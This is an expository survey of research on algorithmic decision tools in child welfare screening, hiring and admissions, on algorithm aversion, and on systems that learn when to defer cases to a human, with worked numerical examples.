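The best argument for these tools is that hotlines already miss many children, some of whom die. Grimon and Mills calculate that in California from 2014 to 2019, most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had an earlier report that nobody investigated. The National Criminal Justice Association quotes Erin Dalton, who runs Allegheny County's human services department, as saying workers should not have to make some 15,000 of these decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information". Decisions can also depend on who is on duty. One Allegheny screener said supervisors' choices used to be surprising and had become more consistent since the tool arrived.

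The California figure shows how much is at stake, but it doesn't measure how many of these children better screening would have found. Agencies leave so many reports uninvestigated that even careful workers would miss some children whose reports looked harmless at the time.

The main argument against the tools is that they concentrate attention on poor families because the government has more records on them. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) discusses research arguing that the child welfare system itself puts families at risk by watching them too closely, and that tools such as the AFST build in this excessive surveillance. An investigation can be frightening even when it finds nothing, and about 37 percent of American children go through one before adulthood. Allegheny County has answered that receiving public benefits lowered the score for 45 percent of families. But a supervisor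 told Cheng and colleagues that other records more common among poor families could still raise it.

The Colorado trial partly addresses this objection, because the teams made children safer without investigating more families. However, it did not measure the harm that investigations did to families. A county that used the same tool to investigate more people, or to replace its workers, could not rely on the trial's results.

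Child welfare agencies have made different choices about predictive tools. The American Civil Liberties Union found in 2021 that 26 states had considered them and 11 were using them. Los Angeles County and Illinois had dropped private companies' tools after short trials, because the tools made many errors and nobody could see how they worked. Los Angeles later began introducing a tool from the AFST's designers. Oregon dropped its tool in 2022. Allegheny County has kept the AFST, and its Department of Human Services now advises other governments on whether such a tool would suit them. Grimon and Mills report in the February 2026 version of their paper that other agencies have adopted the Colorado tool since the trial.

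The Colorado model could not read the screener's notes, because the text of new reports never reached the state's servers. A tool that did read them could take account of much more of the call. But a language model trained on such notes to predict removals would learn which phrases tend to come before a removal, including phrases that reflect a screener's prejudices.

Caseworkers' notes can still reveal problems with a score. *How to Train a Bad Algorithmic Caseworker* (2022) examined the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, which more than 30 states have adopted. Its scores often did not match what the caseworkers who used it had written about the same families' risk. An agency could use a language model to find such mismatches and send them to a supervisor, without using it to make predictions.

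### What a better trial would compare

The next trial would have to be much larger. In Colorado, the estimated fall in diagnosed maltreatment was 0.0019 visits per child, with a standard error of 0.0034. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that small at the usual significance level, a trial needs a standard error of about 0.0007 (0.0019 / 2.8), a fifth as large. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of children, so the trial would need about 25 times as many children, or roughly 117,000. No single county could easily enroll that many, but a group of states could, since American hotlines receive about four million calls a year.

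The states could randomly assign households to four groups. In one, workers would see no score. In another, they would see a score that predicts removal, and in a third, a score trained on hospital records of injury and neglect. In the fourth, they would see a one-page summary of the family's history with no number on it.

If children did better with the hospital-based score than with the removal score, using removal as the proxy would be making children less safe. If they did just as well with the plain summary, agencies could get the same benefit without predicting anything about the family.

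The researchers would also need to ask families how the investigations affected them, and to follow children whose reports the agency closed. They could offer voluntary visits to a random sample of those children's families. Parents with something to hide might refuse, so the researchers would still need hospital and death records for everyone.

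## Does meeting the candidate help? Evidence from hiring and admissions

In 1979, a new law forced the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more students late in the admissions season. The school had already rejected these applicants, largely because of impressions from interviews in which each interviewer asked whatever they wanted. By the end of medical school and a further year of training, the 50 students' dropout rate, grades, clinical work and honors did not differ meaningfully from those of the students originally chosen. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) cites this as a sign that such interviews add little. The case is valuable because schools normally can't see how the applicants they reject would have done (the selective labels problem). But with only 50 students, a small benefit from the interviews could have gone unnoticed.

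### Collecting facts and combining them

An interviewer collects information by asking questions, then combines it with grades, test scores and references to reach a verdict. She could be good at collecting information but bad at combining it.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) compared how well experts and formulas combine data to predict how applicants will do. It pooled 25 samples from 17 studies in which the experts and the formula used the same data, as nearly as possible. The experts knew the jobs and organizations, and in many cases had more information than the formula. The table shows how closely each set of predictions correlated with the actual outcomes.

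| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes, such as finishing a degree | 0.47 | 0.46 |

If predictions and performance both follow a bell curve, an employer whose predictions have a 0.44 correlation with performance will pick the better of two random applicants 64.5 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.28, the rate is 59 percent. An employer might never notice that difference in a single hire but would notice it over thousands.

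The formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples. In the remaining sample, faculty members' ratings of 38 students had a correlation of 0.74, against 0.54 for the formula, but the faculty used a measure of achievement that the formula lacked. Some formulas had an unfair advantage because researchers had fitted them to the same people they were tested on. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this, the formula's lead disappeared for two of the outcomes, but the experts did not outperform it on any.

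Kuncel and colleagues also cite research that looked for residual expertise in such judgments. The researchers fit one equation to predict an expert's ratings from the recorded facts and another to predict the outcome from the same facts. If the expert knows something extra, the part of her ratings that the first equation doesn't predict should correlate with the part of the outcome that the second doesn't predict. That correlation is typically zero or very small. This is evidence against the experts' having extra insight only if they had seen more than the recorded facts, since otherwise they had nothing extra to contribute.

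Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people are effective at collecting information but less effective at combining it. An employer can act on this by having interviewers rate each answer on a fixed scale and then combining the ratings with a formula. Even a small firm with no data of its own can take the formula's weights from published research, or have several experts agree on them in advance.

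### Why interviews feel informative

Dana and colleagues tested how little it takes to produce the illusion of validity that Kahneman felt when he assessed officer candidates.

In one study, 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interviewed another student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's grade average for one semester. Before predicting, the interviewers saw the student's earlier average and learned that it was the best statistical predictor. About a third of the interviewers could ask only yes-or-no or either-or questions, and halfway through, the interviewee secretly began to answer at random. If the last two words of a question began with letters from the same half of the alphabet, the answer was yes; otherwise it was no. "Do you study every day?" would get a yes and "Do you study at night?" a no, regardless of the student's actual habits.

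The random interviews went ahead without trouble. Interviewers who received random answers gave an average rating of 3.31 on a four-point scale of whether the interview had given them valuable information. Those who got honest answers to the same kind of question averaged 3.00, and those who could ask anything averaged 3.12. The differences could be due to chance, but the interviewers showed no sign of finding random answers less useful than honest ones.

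Dana and colleagues attribute this to "sensemaking", the habit of fitting whatever one hears into a coherent story. They describe a job applicant who arrived 25 minutes late because somebody had told her the wrong time. She thought she was early, so she was relaxed, and one interviewer admired her composure despite being late. The panel could equally have decided that she was arrogant, and it asked no questions that would have tested either interpretation.

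The interviews also seemed to make the predictions worse. Predictions made after an interview correlated 0.31 with the actual grades. When the same people predicted the grades of a student they had not met, the correlation was 0.61, and using the student's earlier average as the prediction would have given 0.65. Irrelevant details can draw attention away from a good predictor, an effect psychologists call dilution.

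The loss of accuracy did not recur in a second experiment, in which 64 students watched recorded interviews. Their predictions were about equally poor with an interview (0.28) and without one (0.26). Of the 32 who watched a random interview, 19 thought it was genuine. Interviews did not help in either experiment, but the evidence that they harm accuracy comes from the first, which used only seven semester averages from five interviewees. Employers also seldom have a predictor as good as past grades are for future grades, so an interview may have less useful information to dilute.

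When Dana and colleagues described the first experiment to another 169 students, 57 percent still said they would rather predict with a random interview than with none.

The case against these free-form conversations is weaker for structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same job-related questions. Reviews that Dana and colleagues cite find that structured interviews predict job performance somewhat better.

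### Hiring against the test

Grades are a convenient outcome for an experiment, but managers want to know who will do well at work. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-center work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating and could ignore it.

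Turnover was the firms' main worry. The median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training. After a site adopted the test, new hires stayed just over 25 percent longer.

Managers often overruled the test. They may have learned something valuable in an interview, or they may have just liked the applicant. Hoffman and colleagues distinguish these explanations by comparing managers. Those who make more exceptions should end up with better workers if managers overrule the test only when they know something useful, and with worse workers if many exceptions come from bias or error.

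To compare managers fairly, the researchers adjusted for differences in their applicant pools. They calculated each manager's exception rate by counting every pair in which the manager hired the lower-rated applicant instead of the higher-rated one, then dividing by the largest possible number of such pairs. Suppose ten greens and ten yellows apply for five jobs, and the manager hires three greens and two yellows. Each of the two yellows was hired ahead of seven greens, making 14 pairs. Hiring five yellows would have made 50, so the exception rate is 28 percent. The average in the data was 22 percent.

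Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner: an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with stays about 6 percent shorter, even among managers at the same site with similar applicants. Some applicants whom a manager passed over were hired a month or more later. Greens passed over for reds stayed 14 percent longer than those reds, and yellows passed over for reds stayed 12 percent longer. Greens passed over for yellows stayed only 4 percent longer than those yellows, a difference that could be due to chance.

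Hoffman and colleagues could not see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would wrongly seem to have made an exception. But the result held when they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs. The result doesn't mean that every exception was a mistake, and a firm might do better by limiting the number of exceptions than by banning them.

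### When a machine asks the questions

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment in which AI conducted some job interviews but humans made every hiring decision. If people are better at collecting information than at combining it, a firm might be expected to do the reverse, keeping human interviewers and automating the decision. A recruitment company in the Philippines received about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs. It randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent followed the same guide as the recruiters, with up to 14 topics and room for follow-up questions. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardized test, then decided whether to make an offer.

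Most of the company's recruiters expected the AI's interviews to be worse. In fact, 9.73 percent of the applicants assigned to the AI got an offer, compared with 8.70 percent of those assigned to a person. They were also 18 percent more likely to start work and 17 percent more likely to stay at least a month. More lenient recruiters could have produced the extra offers, but among applicants who accepted an offer, those the AI had interviewed were still 6 percent more likely to last the month. In a 2026 revision, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the productivity of the people hired did not decline. (Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study ended.)

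The reason the AI did better is less clear. Its interviews covered more topics on average, but 42 percent of them counted as comprehensive, only slightly more than the recruiters' 39 percent. Recruiters normally assessed applicants they had interviewed themselves, while those assessing the AI's interviews had only a recording and a transcript. These recruiters gave less weight to the interview and more to the language test, which may explain some of the gain.

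The experiment shows that a person doesn't need to ask the interview questions, at least for high-volume work with a standard script, though people still chose what the script should cover. It does not show whether the hiring decision needs a person, because a person made it in every group. Together with the results of Kuncel and Hoffman, the experiment suggests that a firm that automates its interviews but leaves hiring decisions to its recruiters may be keeping people in the part of the process where they predict worst. The firm may have other reasons to keep them there, such as having someone to answer for the decision.

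According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian himself thinks voice AI currently best suits high-volume, structured roles. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) adds that in a fluent conversation, candidates can still benefit from a way of speaking unrelated to the job.

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested AI interviews for junior technology jobs. In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants completed an AI interview, and the researchers randomly varied whether recruiters saw the AI's report or only the résumé and a score based on it. A hiring manager then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which recruiter had chosen them. The pass rate was 46 percent for candidates chosen with the report and 29 percent for those chosen without it. A second experiment in a live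 hiring process found a gap of 20 percentage points, but the standard error was 11.8 points, so the gap could be due to chance.

The report may have helped by checking what applicants claimed. In the second experiment, about 21 percent of those who completed the AI interview had listed a required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. But both experiments measured success by another human interview, and Aka and colleagues have no data on how anyone performed in the job. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the AI interviewer.

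Three-quarters of the people invited to these AI interviews never completed one. Aka and colleagues also describe an experiment from *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026). Requiring applicants to record answers for an AI to assess cut the share who continued by about 53 percent, and the most qualified applicants and women were especially likely to drop out. In the Philippines, by contrast, 78 percent of applicants who had a choice chose the AI, and only 5 percent of those assigned to it ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine. A firm that copies the method could therefore get a very different pool of applicants.

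### Two scores for the same student

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested how far an arbitrary score can sway an admissions officer who has read the whole file. They built two models for a highly selective American university, using the same method but training one on a single year of past admissions and the other on two. The models were almost equally accurate, yet they put 73 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications in 2022, admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen by a virtual coin toss.

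The officers saw one number and no sign that another model had produced a different one. The experiment therefore tests whether the score they happened to see affected their decisions, not how they would respond to a warning that a score was uncertain.

Which score they saw made little difference. When the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, this university admits few applicants. About 40 of every 1,000 applicants shown with the lower score got in. The best estimate for the same people with the higher score is 44, and the data are consistent with anything from about 37 to 50. At the upper end of that range, ten more students would get in, which would matter a great deal to them.

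Lee and colleagues see the result as a sign that professional judgment can keep arbitrary variation in a model from affecting decisions. The officers may also have paid little attention to the score. The models predicted whether the university would admit someone, so their scores mostly reflected what admissions officers like them had decided before. The study did not measure whether the officers chose well, and Lee and colleagues doubt that admissions decisions have a single correct answer to check against.

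### What the measurements leave out

Defenders of judgment can make a similar complaint about hiring research. It measures success by supervisors' ratings, time in the job, whether a worker stays through the first month, or whether a candidate gets a second interview. A manager could be right to hire a slightly slower worker because she will calm an unhappy team, but the hire would look like a mistake by most of these measures.

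Hoffman and colleagues partly answer this with data on output per hour, available for about a quarter of the workers. They found no evidence that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive workers. But these employees worked alone on a single task, and the managers who hired them did not usually supervise them. Hoffman and colleagues accept that judgment may be worth more in complex jobs, and cite research in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals recognized quality that CVs and other measures had missed.

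An interview may also be worthwhile if it catches the few applicants who would do serious damage. Dana and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that interviewers can identify these applicants without many false alarms. Their experiments on grades did not test whether they can.

Another objection is that formulas favor the kinds of people a firm has hired before. A firm that has always hired from the same few universities has plenty of data on their graduates and almost none on anyone else. If it ranks applicants by predicted success, it may never hire the others, and without hiring them it can't learn where the formula is wrong about them. Formulas don't always narrow hiring in this way, however. Aka and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Bo Cowgill in which a machine-learning résumé screener made better choices than human reviewers and also raised the interview rate for nontraditional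 candidates.

### Putting a number on taking a chance

Recruiters sometimes answer this objection by "taking a chance on someone". The economists Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman treat hiring as a problem of exploration, in which an employer chooses people partly for what it will learn from them. A rule can do this by ranking applicants on

score = p + k × s,

where p is the predicted chance of success, s is the uncertainty of that prediction, and k sets how much the employer is willing to pay to learn. The second term is an exploration bonus.

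Suppose a firm has hired 400 graduates of its usual universities, of whom 70 percent did well, and ten self-taught applicants, of whom six did well. For a success rate p among n people, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which is 0.02 for the graduates and 0.15 for the self-taught. If the firm scores each group by its success rate plus k standard errors, with k = 1, the graduates score 0.72 and the self-taught 0.75. The firm therefore tries another self-taught applicant, even though their success rate so far is lower.

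The bonus shrinks as the firm learns. If it hires ten more self-taught people and six do well, their score falls to 0.71 and the firm goes back to hiring graduates. If nine of the ten do well, their overall success rate is 75 percent, and they are the better choice even without a bonus.

At the original rates, the firm should expect six successes from the ten trial hires instead of seven. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the true rate for self-taught applicants is 80 percent, and a two-in-three chance that it is 50 percent. If it hires 100 people a year and finds out that the rate is 80 percent, it gains ten successes a year by switching. The expected gain is about three successes a year, against a one-time loss of one. Ten hires would not establish the true rate this clearly, but an employer that hires often still has good reason to experiment. An employer has almost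 no reason to do so if it will never fill the post again.

A recruiter who takes chances on instinct could produce the same information, but only if somebody records which hires were gambles and how they turned out. She may also take a chance on an applicant because she has noticed their determination. She is then claiming to know more than the formula, and the firm can test that claim by recording her rating. The bonus covers only chances taken out of ignorance. Somebody also has to decide which kinds of people count as unfamiliar, and whether it is fair to hire someone who may have left a secure job for a post in which the firm half expects them to fail.

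### A lottery for disputed applicants

An employer could test whether its recruiters should be able to overrule a hiring formula by experimenting only on the applicants they disagree about. Suppose 1,000 applicants reach the final stage. A recruiter rates each one and says whether to hire them, and a formula that includes her ratings also selects whom to hire. The two agree on 800 applicants. Of the remaining 200, 100 are chosen only by the recruiter and 100 only by the formula. The firm hires half of each group by lottery, then compares how well the 50 hires from each group do.

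With 50 people in each group, the firm could reliably detect only a gap in success rates of about 27 percentage points or more. Detecting a ten-point gap would take roughly 380 people in each group, so several employers would have to pool their results or one would have to continue for years. They would also need a better measure of success than a month without quitting. Colleagues and customers who don't know how each hire was chosen could rate that person after a year or two, and the firms could check whether the hires' teams improved.

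The firms could test whether meeting the candidate helps by randomly assigning applicants to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI, or no interview, and letting the same kind of formula choose in all three groups. They would also have to hire a few applicants whom both the recruiter and the formula had rejected. The medical school in Houston admitted applicants it had rejected only because the law required it.

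## Is resistance to algorithms a mistake? Research on algorithm aversion

A manager who overrules a hiring test may have relevant information that the test doesn't measure, or may simply distrust it. Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people prefer human judgment to an algorithm that is at least as accurate. Many researchers use the term more loosely to mean any preference for human judgment, which makes it harder to tell from their results whether the preference is a mistake.

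### Losing faith after seeing errors

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people, mostly young adults, to act as a business school admissions officer. Participants predicted how well real past students had done, using application data such as test scores and essay quality. Before the last ten predictions, they had to choose whether their own predictions or those of a statistical model would count for all ten. They knew the model used the same data. They earned a dollar each time the prediction that counted fell within five percentiles of the student's actual percentile.

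Before choosing between the model's predictions and their own, some participants saw how the model did on 15 other students, some made their own predictions for 15 students and saw the results, some saw both, and some saw neither. Those who had seen the model's results were much less likely to choose it, even if it had done better than they had. Seeing their own errors did not significantly put people off their own predictions. The model would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions.

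The same thing happened when people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, even though their errors were almost twice as large as the model's. It also happened when people chose between the model and another participant, so pride in their own work can't be the whole explanation. Across five experiments, 83 percent of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, yet they were still among the least likely to choose it.

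Losing some confidence in the model was reasonable. In one of the airline experiments, people who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. The model got about six right, and they got about two. Anyone who saw both sets of results had reason to think less of both forecasters and still prefer the model. People who saw only the model's errors had a better excuse for rejecting it, since they had nothing to compare those errors with.

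### A small amount of control

The same researchers then looked for a way to make people more willing to use an imperfect model. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) told 288 participants that a model's predictions of students' math scores were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32 percent chose the model when they could not change its predictions, compared with 76 percent when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles.

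A second experiment with 816 people varied how much they could adjust the model. When they could not adjust it, 47 percent chose the model. When they could adjust it by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71, 71 and 68 percent chose it. In both experiments, people who could adjust the model made smaller errors on average than people who could not, because more of them used it.

People valued being able to adjust the model's prediction for a student by two percentiles about as much as being able to adjust it by ten. Two percentiles is almost useless to someone who thinks the model is badly wrong, so most people probably wanted some say in the result more than a way to fix particular mistakes. An employer could get staff to accept a good model by letting them make small adjustments. But a hotline screener who learns that a dangerous relative is visiting may need to move a family from the bottom of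 the scale to the top, which a small adjustment would not allow.

### People who preferred the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often trust algorithms more than other people. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Some read that it came from an algorithm and the others that it came from earlier participants. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

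weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward the advice when it seemed to come from an algorithm, and 30% when it seemed to come from earlier participants. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would therefore move to 152 in the first case and 149 in the second. The pattern was similar when participants predicted the popularity of songs or whether one stranger would find another attractive. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result for attraction, and on average they expected participants to rely more on advice from people.

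These findings are compatible with Dietvorst's, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing anyone's results. Eighty-eight percent of people chose the algorithm over another participant, and 66 percent chose it over themselves. A patient who encounters a diagnostic model once is in a similar position to Logg's participants, while staff who use a score every day are more like Dietvorst's, because they see it go wrong.

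Seventy national security professionals gave less weight to advice than 301 members of the public did, whether it came from people or an algorithm. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's. But the comparison covered only three events, too few to show whether the professionals' caution would make their forecasts less accurate in the long run. For one of those events, the advice gave a 12 percent chance to the outcome that occurred.

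### What people prefer on average

Researchers who pool such experiments usually report the size of a preference as Cohen's d:

d = (average rating of the AI − average rating of the person) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how much ratings vary between participants. Suppose people rate their willingness to accept a diagnosis on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If they give a doctor 5 on average and an AI 4.25, then d is −0.50. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person rating the AI will give a higher rating than one rating the doctor about 36 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no preference.

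*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin et al., 2025) pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI when it seemed more capable than humans and personal treatment seemed unnecessary (d = 0.27). Otherwise they preferred humans (d = −0.50). The table shows all four combinations of these two conditions, with eight extreme results removed.

| Does AI seem more capable? | Does personal treatment seem necessary? | d |
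|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 |
| No | No | −0.47 |

Superior ability was therefore not enough when people thought a decision called for personal treatment. Results varied widely between studies. Even for the combination most favorable to AI, Qin and colleagues estimate that 80 percent of new studies would find an effect size (d) between −0.14 and 0.67. All the studies date from 2022 or earlier, before ChatGPT came into wide use.

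Two other meta-analyses found less resistance. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average d of −0.21, or about a third of a point in the doctor example. Resistance was stronger in transportation and public safety than in business, weaker in more realistic studies, and close to zero in the most recent years. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) found an average of −0.15 and also found that acceptance had risen over time.

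These analyses probably share many experiments, so their results do not independently confirm one another. Their findings on robots also conflict. Zehnle and colleagues found that responses were most negative to AI with a physical body, while Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body.

Two papers on choices between a human and an algorithm found no general resistance to algorithms. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) reports that consumers preferred algorithms to humans for making decisions about them in a range of representative scenarios. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people split about equally between the two. Many switched to the algorithm after learning more about it, but many others did not.

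These averages don't measure how often people are mistaken. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) point out in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* that preferring a person appears to be a mistake when the algorithm performs better, but not when the person does. When nobody knows which is better, the preference may or may not be a mistake.

### Four reasons to prefer a person

Whether it is a mistake to resist an algorithm that is more accurate on average depends on the reason for resisting it. If people prefer a human's judgment for a particular reason, that preference should weaken when the situation changes so that the reason no longer applies.

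| Reason for preferring a person | The preference should weaken when |
|---|---|
| Overreacting to visible mistakes | People have not seen the algorithm make any |
| Believing that one's own case is special | The decision is about somebody else |
| Wanting a person to answer for the decision | A person takes responsibility for it |
| Knowing that the model lacks a relevant fact | The model receives that fact |

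Dietvorst's experiments are good evidence of overreaction, because the researchers knew that the model was better and controlled who saw its mistakes. A related error is to hold algorithms to a stricter standard of clarity than human judgment. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) found that people resist medical AI partly because it seems hard to understand, and partly because they wrongly think they understand how doctors decide.

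People also resist medical AI because they believe their own case is special. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found that people worried an AI would overlook what was unique about them. Those who saw themselves as more unique resisted it more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the care as personalized, and when the patient was somebody else. Resisting AI only for oneself looks like a mistake, because a model that overlooks unusual features would overlook them in other patients too.

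Some patients who think they are unusual are right. Suppose a model is correct for 90 percent of typical patients but only 50 percent of those with a rare condition, who make up one patient in 20. Its overall accuracy is 88 percent. If a doctor is correct for 85 percent of both groups, typical patients should choose the model, but patients with the rare condition should choose the doctor. A patient needs some evidence of having the rare condition, such as an earlier diagnosis, because many typical patients will also feel unusual.

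People will accept medical AI if it is accurate enough. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalyzed three of Longoni's experiments, in which participants compared two providers on a seven-point scale, with ratings above 4 favoring the second. For skin cancer screening, the average rating was 4.64 when the second provider was a slightly more accurate AI and 5.97 when it was a much more accurate one.

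Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, replied that they had never claimed people always refuse AI. They think people treat the use of AI as a drawback to weigh against accuracy and price. In one of their experiments, where accuracy ranged from 81 to 87 percent and price from $20 to $60, whether the provider was human mattered slightly more to people than accuracy did, and much more than price. A patient loses no accuracy by picking a doctor over an equally accurate AI, but one who picks an 81 percent accurate doctor over an 87 percent accurate AI accepts six more errors in every 100 cases, and needs a better reason for that than feeling unusual.

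It is harder to tell how much people want a person to answer for the decision. Resistance to medical AI disappeared when the AI only supported a doctor who made the decision. Li and colleagues found that people accepted AI less readily when it acted than when it advised, and less readily in moral tasks such as court decisions. These findings would fit a desire for accountability, but a doctor who makes the final decision can also listen to the patient or catch a mistake. Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the doctor's role the same and varying only whether she must explain a bad result and face the consequences. Wanting this kind of accountability isn't an error about accuracy, just as believing that a prisoner is owed a hearing isn't.

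Most of these experiments can't test whether people resist a model because they know a fact it lacks. In the forecasting experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues gave people and the model the same information. Participants in two of the admissions experiments still rated the human forecaster as better than the model at detecting exceptions. They may have brought this belief from everyday life, where it is sometimes true, as it was for the Allegheny screeners who knew about the visiting relative.

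Sunstein and Gaffe list the belief that experts have unique knowledge as one cause of algorithm aversion. Whether that belief is mistaken depends on the expert. The emergency doctors who treated bleeding patients probably had information that the risk score lacked, but most bail judges and hiring managers who often departed from an algorithm got worse results.

A forecasting experiment could test this reason by telling half the participants a useful fact that the model lacks, such as a student's serious illness during the course, and the other half an irrelevant one, such as the student's favorite sport. If the first group overruled the model much more often than the second, and mainly in the right direction, they would be using their knowledge sensibly. If both groups overruled it equally often, they would probably be resisting it for some other reason.

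### Accepting bad advice

Sunstein and Gaffe note that preferring an algorithm can also be a mistake. The same people can rely on an algorithm both too little and too much. In Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own opinions, but its uncertain predictions still misled them. They needed to rely on the AI more in some cases and less in others.

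A measure of how much people rely on an algorithm would not show this. Suppose an algorithm makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations and 80 are right. Two caseworkers each follow 75 of them and do the opposite in the other 25 cases. One chooses which 25 to reject at random, so she rejects about 20 good recommendations and 5 bad ones, and makes about 65 correct decisions. The other rejects 10 good recommendations and 15 bad ones, and makes 85 correct decisions.

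Attempts to reduce algorithm aversion can therefore help one caseworker and harm the other. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 32 experiments on such attempts and found an average effect of 0.23, on a scale similar to d. Changing the setting in which people use the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55. One of the approaches they consider most promising is telling people how many others found the algorithm useful. A caseworker can't tell from that message whether the algorithm is right about a particular family. If it persuaded both caseworkers to follow every recommendation, the one who had been choosing at random would go from 65 correct decisions to 80, and her colleague would drop from 85 to 80.

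## Can a system learn when to hand a case to a person?

Some caseworkers do no better than chance at choosing which of an algorithm's recommendations to reject. An agency could rely less on their choices if the system itself selected which cases to pass to a person.

### The reject option

The oldest way to do this is the reject option, in which a model declines to answer when its confidence is low. C. K. Chow worked out the trade-off between making errors and declining to answer in papers of 1957 and 1970, starting with machines that recognize characters. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and passing a case to a person costs c. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, giving it has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the model should decline when

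1 − p > c.

If c is 0.2, the model answers only when it is at least 80 percent confident. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites research showing that this rule performs poorly when the model's probability estimates are far off.

Penalizing a system by the same amount each time it defers to a person assumes that people are equally good at every kind of case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a model that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer. The model is often wrong about tumors that lack pigment, so it passes them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognizing these tumors, patients would be better off with the model's uncertain answer.

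### Comparing the model with the person

Madras and colleagues therefore proposed learning to defer, which also takes account of the person's strengths and weaknesses. The system needs past cases with known outcomes and a record of what people decided in them. It learns to minimize the average, over all cases, of

(1 − s) × (model's loss) + s × (person's loss + cost of review),

where s is 1 if the system hands the case over and 0 if it doesn't. Let x stand for the recorded facts of a case, and let E[loss | x] be the average loss among cases with those facts. The best rule is to hand the case over when

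E[person's loss | x] + cost of review < E[model's loss | x].

The reject option is the special case in which the person's expected loss is always the same.

Suppose an agency has 800 routine cases and 200 complex ones. The model is wrong in 10 percent of the routine cases and 40 percent of the complex ones, while a person is wrong in 20 percent and 25 percent, respectively.

| Who decides | Errors in routine cases | Errors in complex cases | Total |
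|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| The person | 160 | 50 | 210 |
| The model for routine cases, the person for complex ones | 80 | 50 | 130 |

The person makes more errors than the model overall, but the two together make fewer than either alone, which is called complementarity. The 200 reviews prevent 30 errors, so they are worthwhile if the burden of each review is less than 0.15 times the harm of an error. If the person instead erred in 45 percent of the complex cases, handing them over would raise the total to 170 errors. A system using only the reject option might still hand them over, because the model would be just as unsure as before.

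Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train the model and the rule for handing cases to a person together. A simple model that no longer has to handle complex cases can specialize in routine ones. If specializing cut its error rate on those cases from 10 to 7 percent, the total in the example would fall from 130 to 106.

A test of the method used small pictures of ten kinds of object and a simulated person who recognized five kinds perfectly and guessed at the rest. After training on 2,000 pictures, the system was right 70 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for a system that learned the model's and the person's strengths separately.

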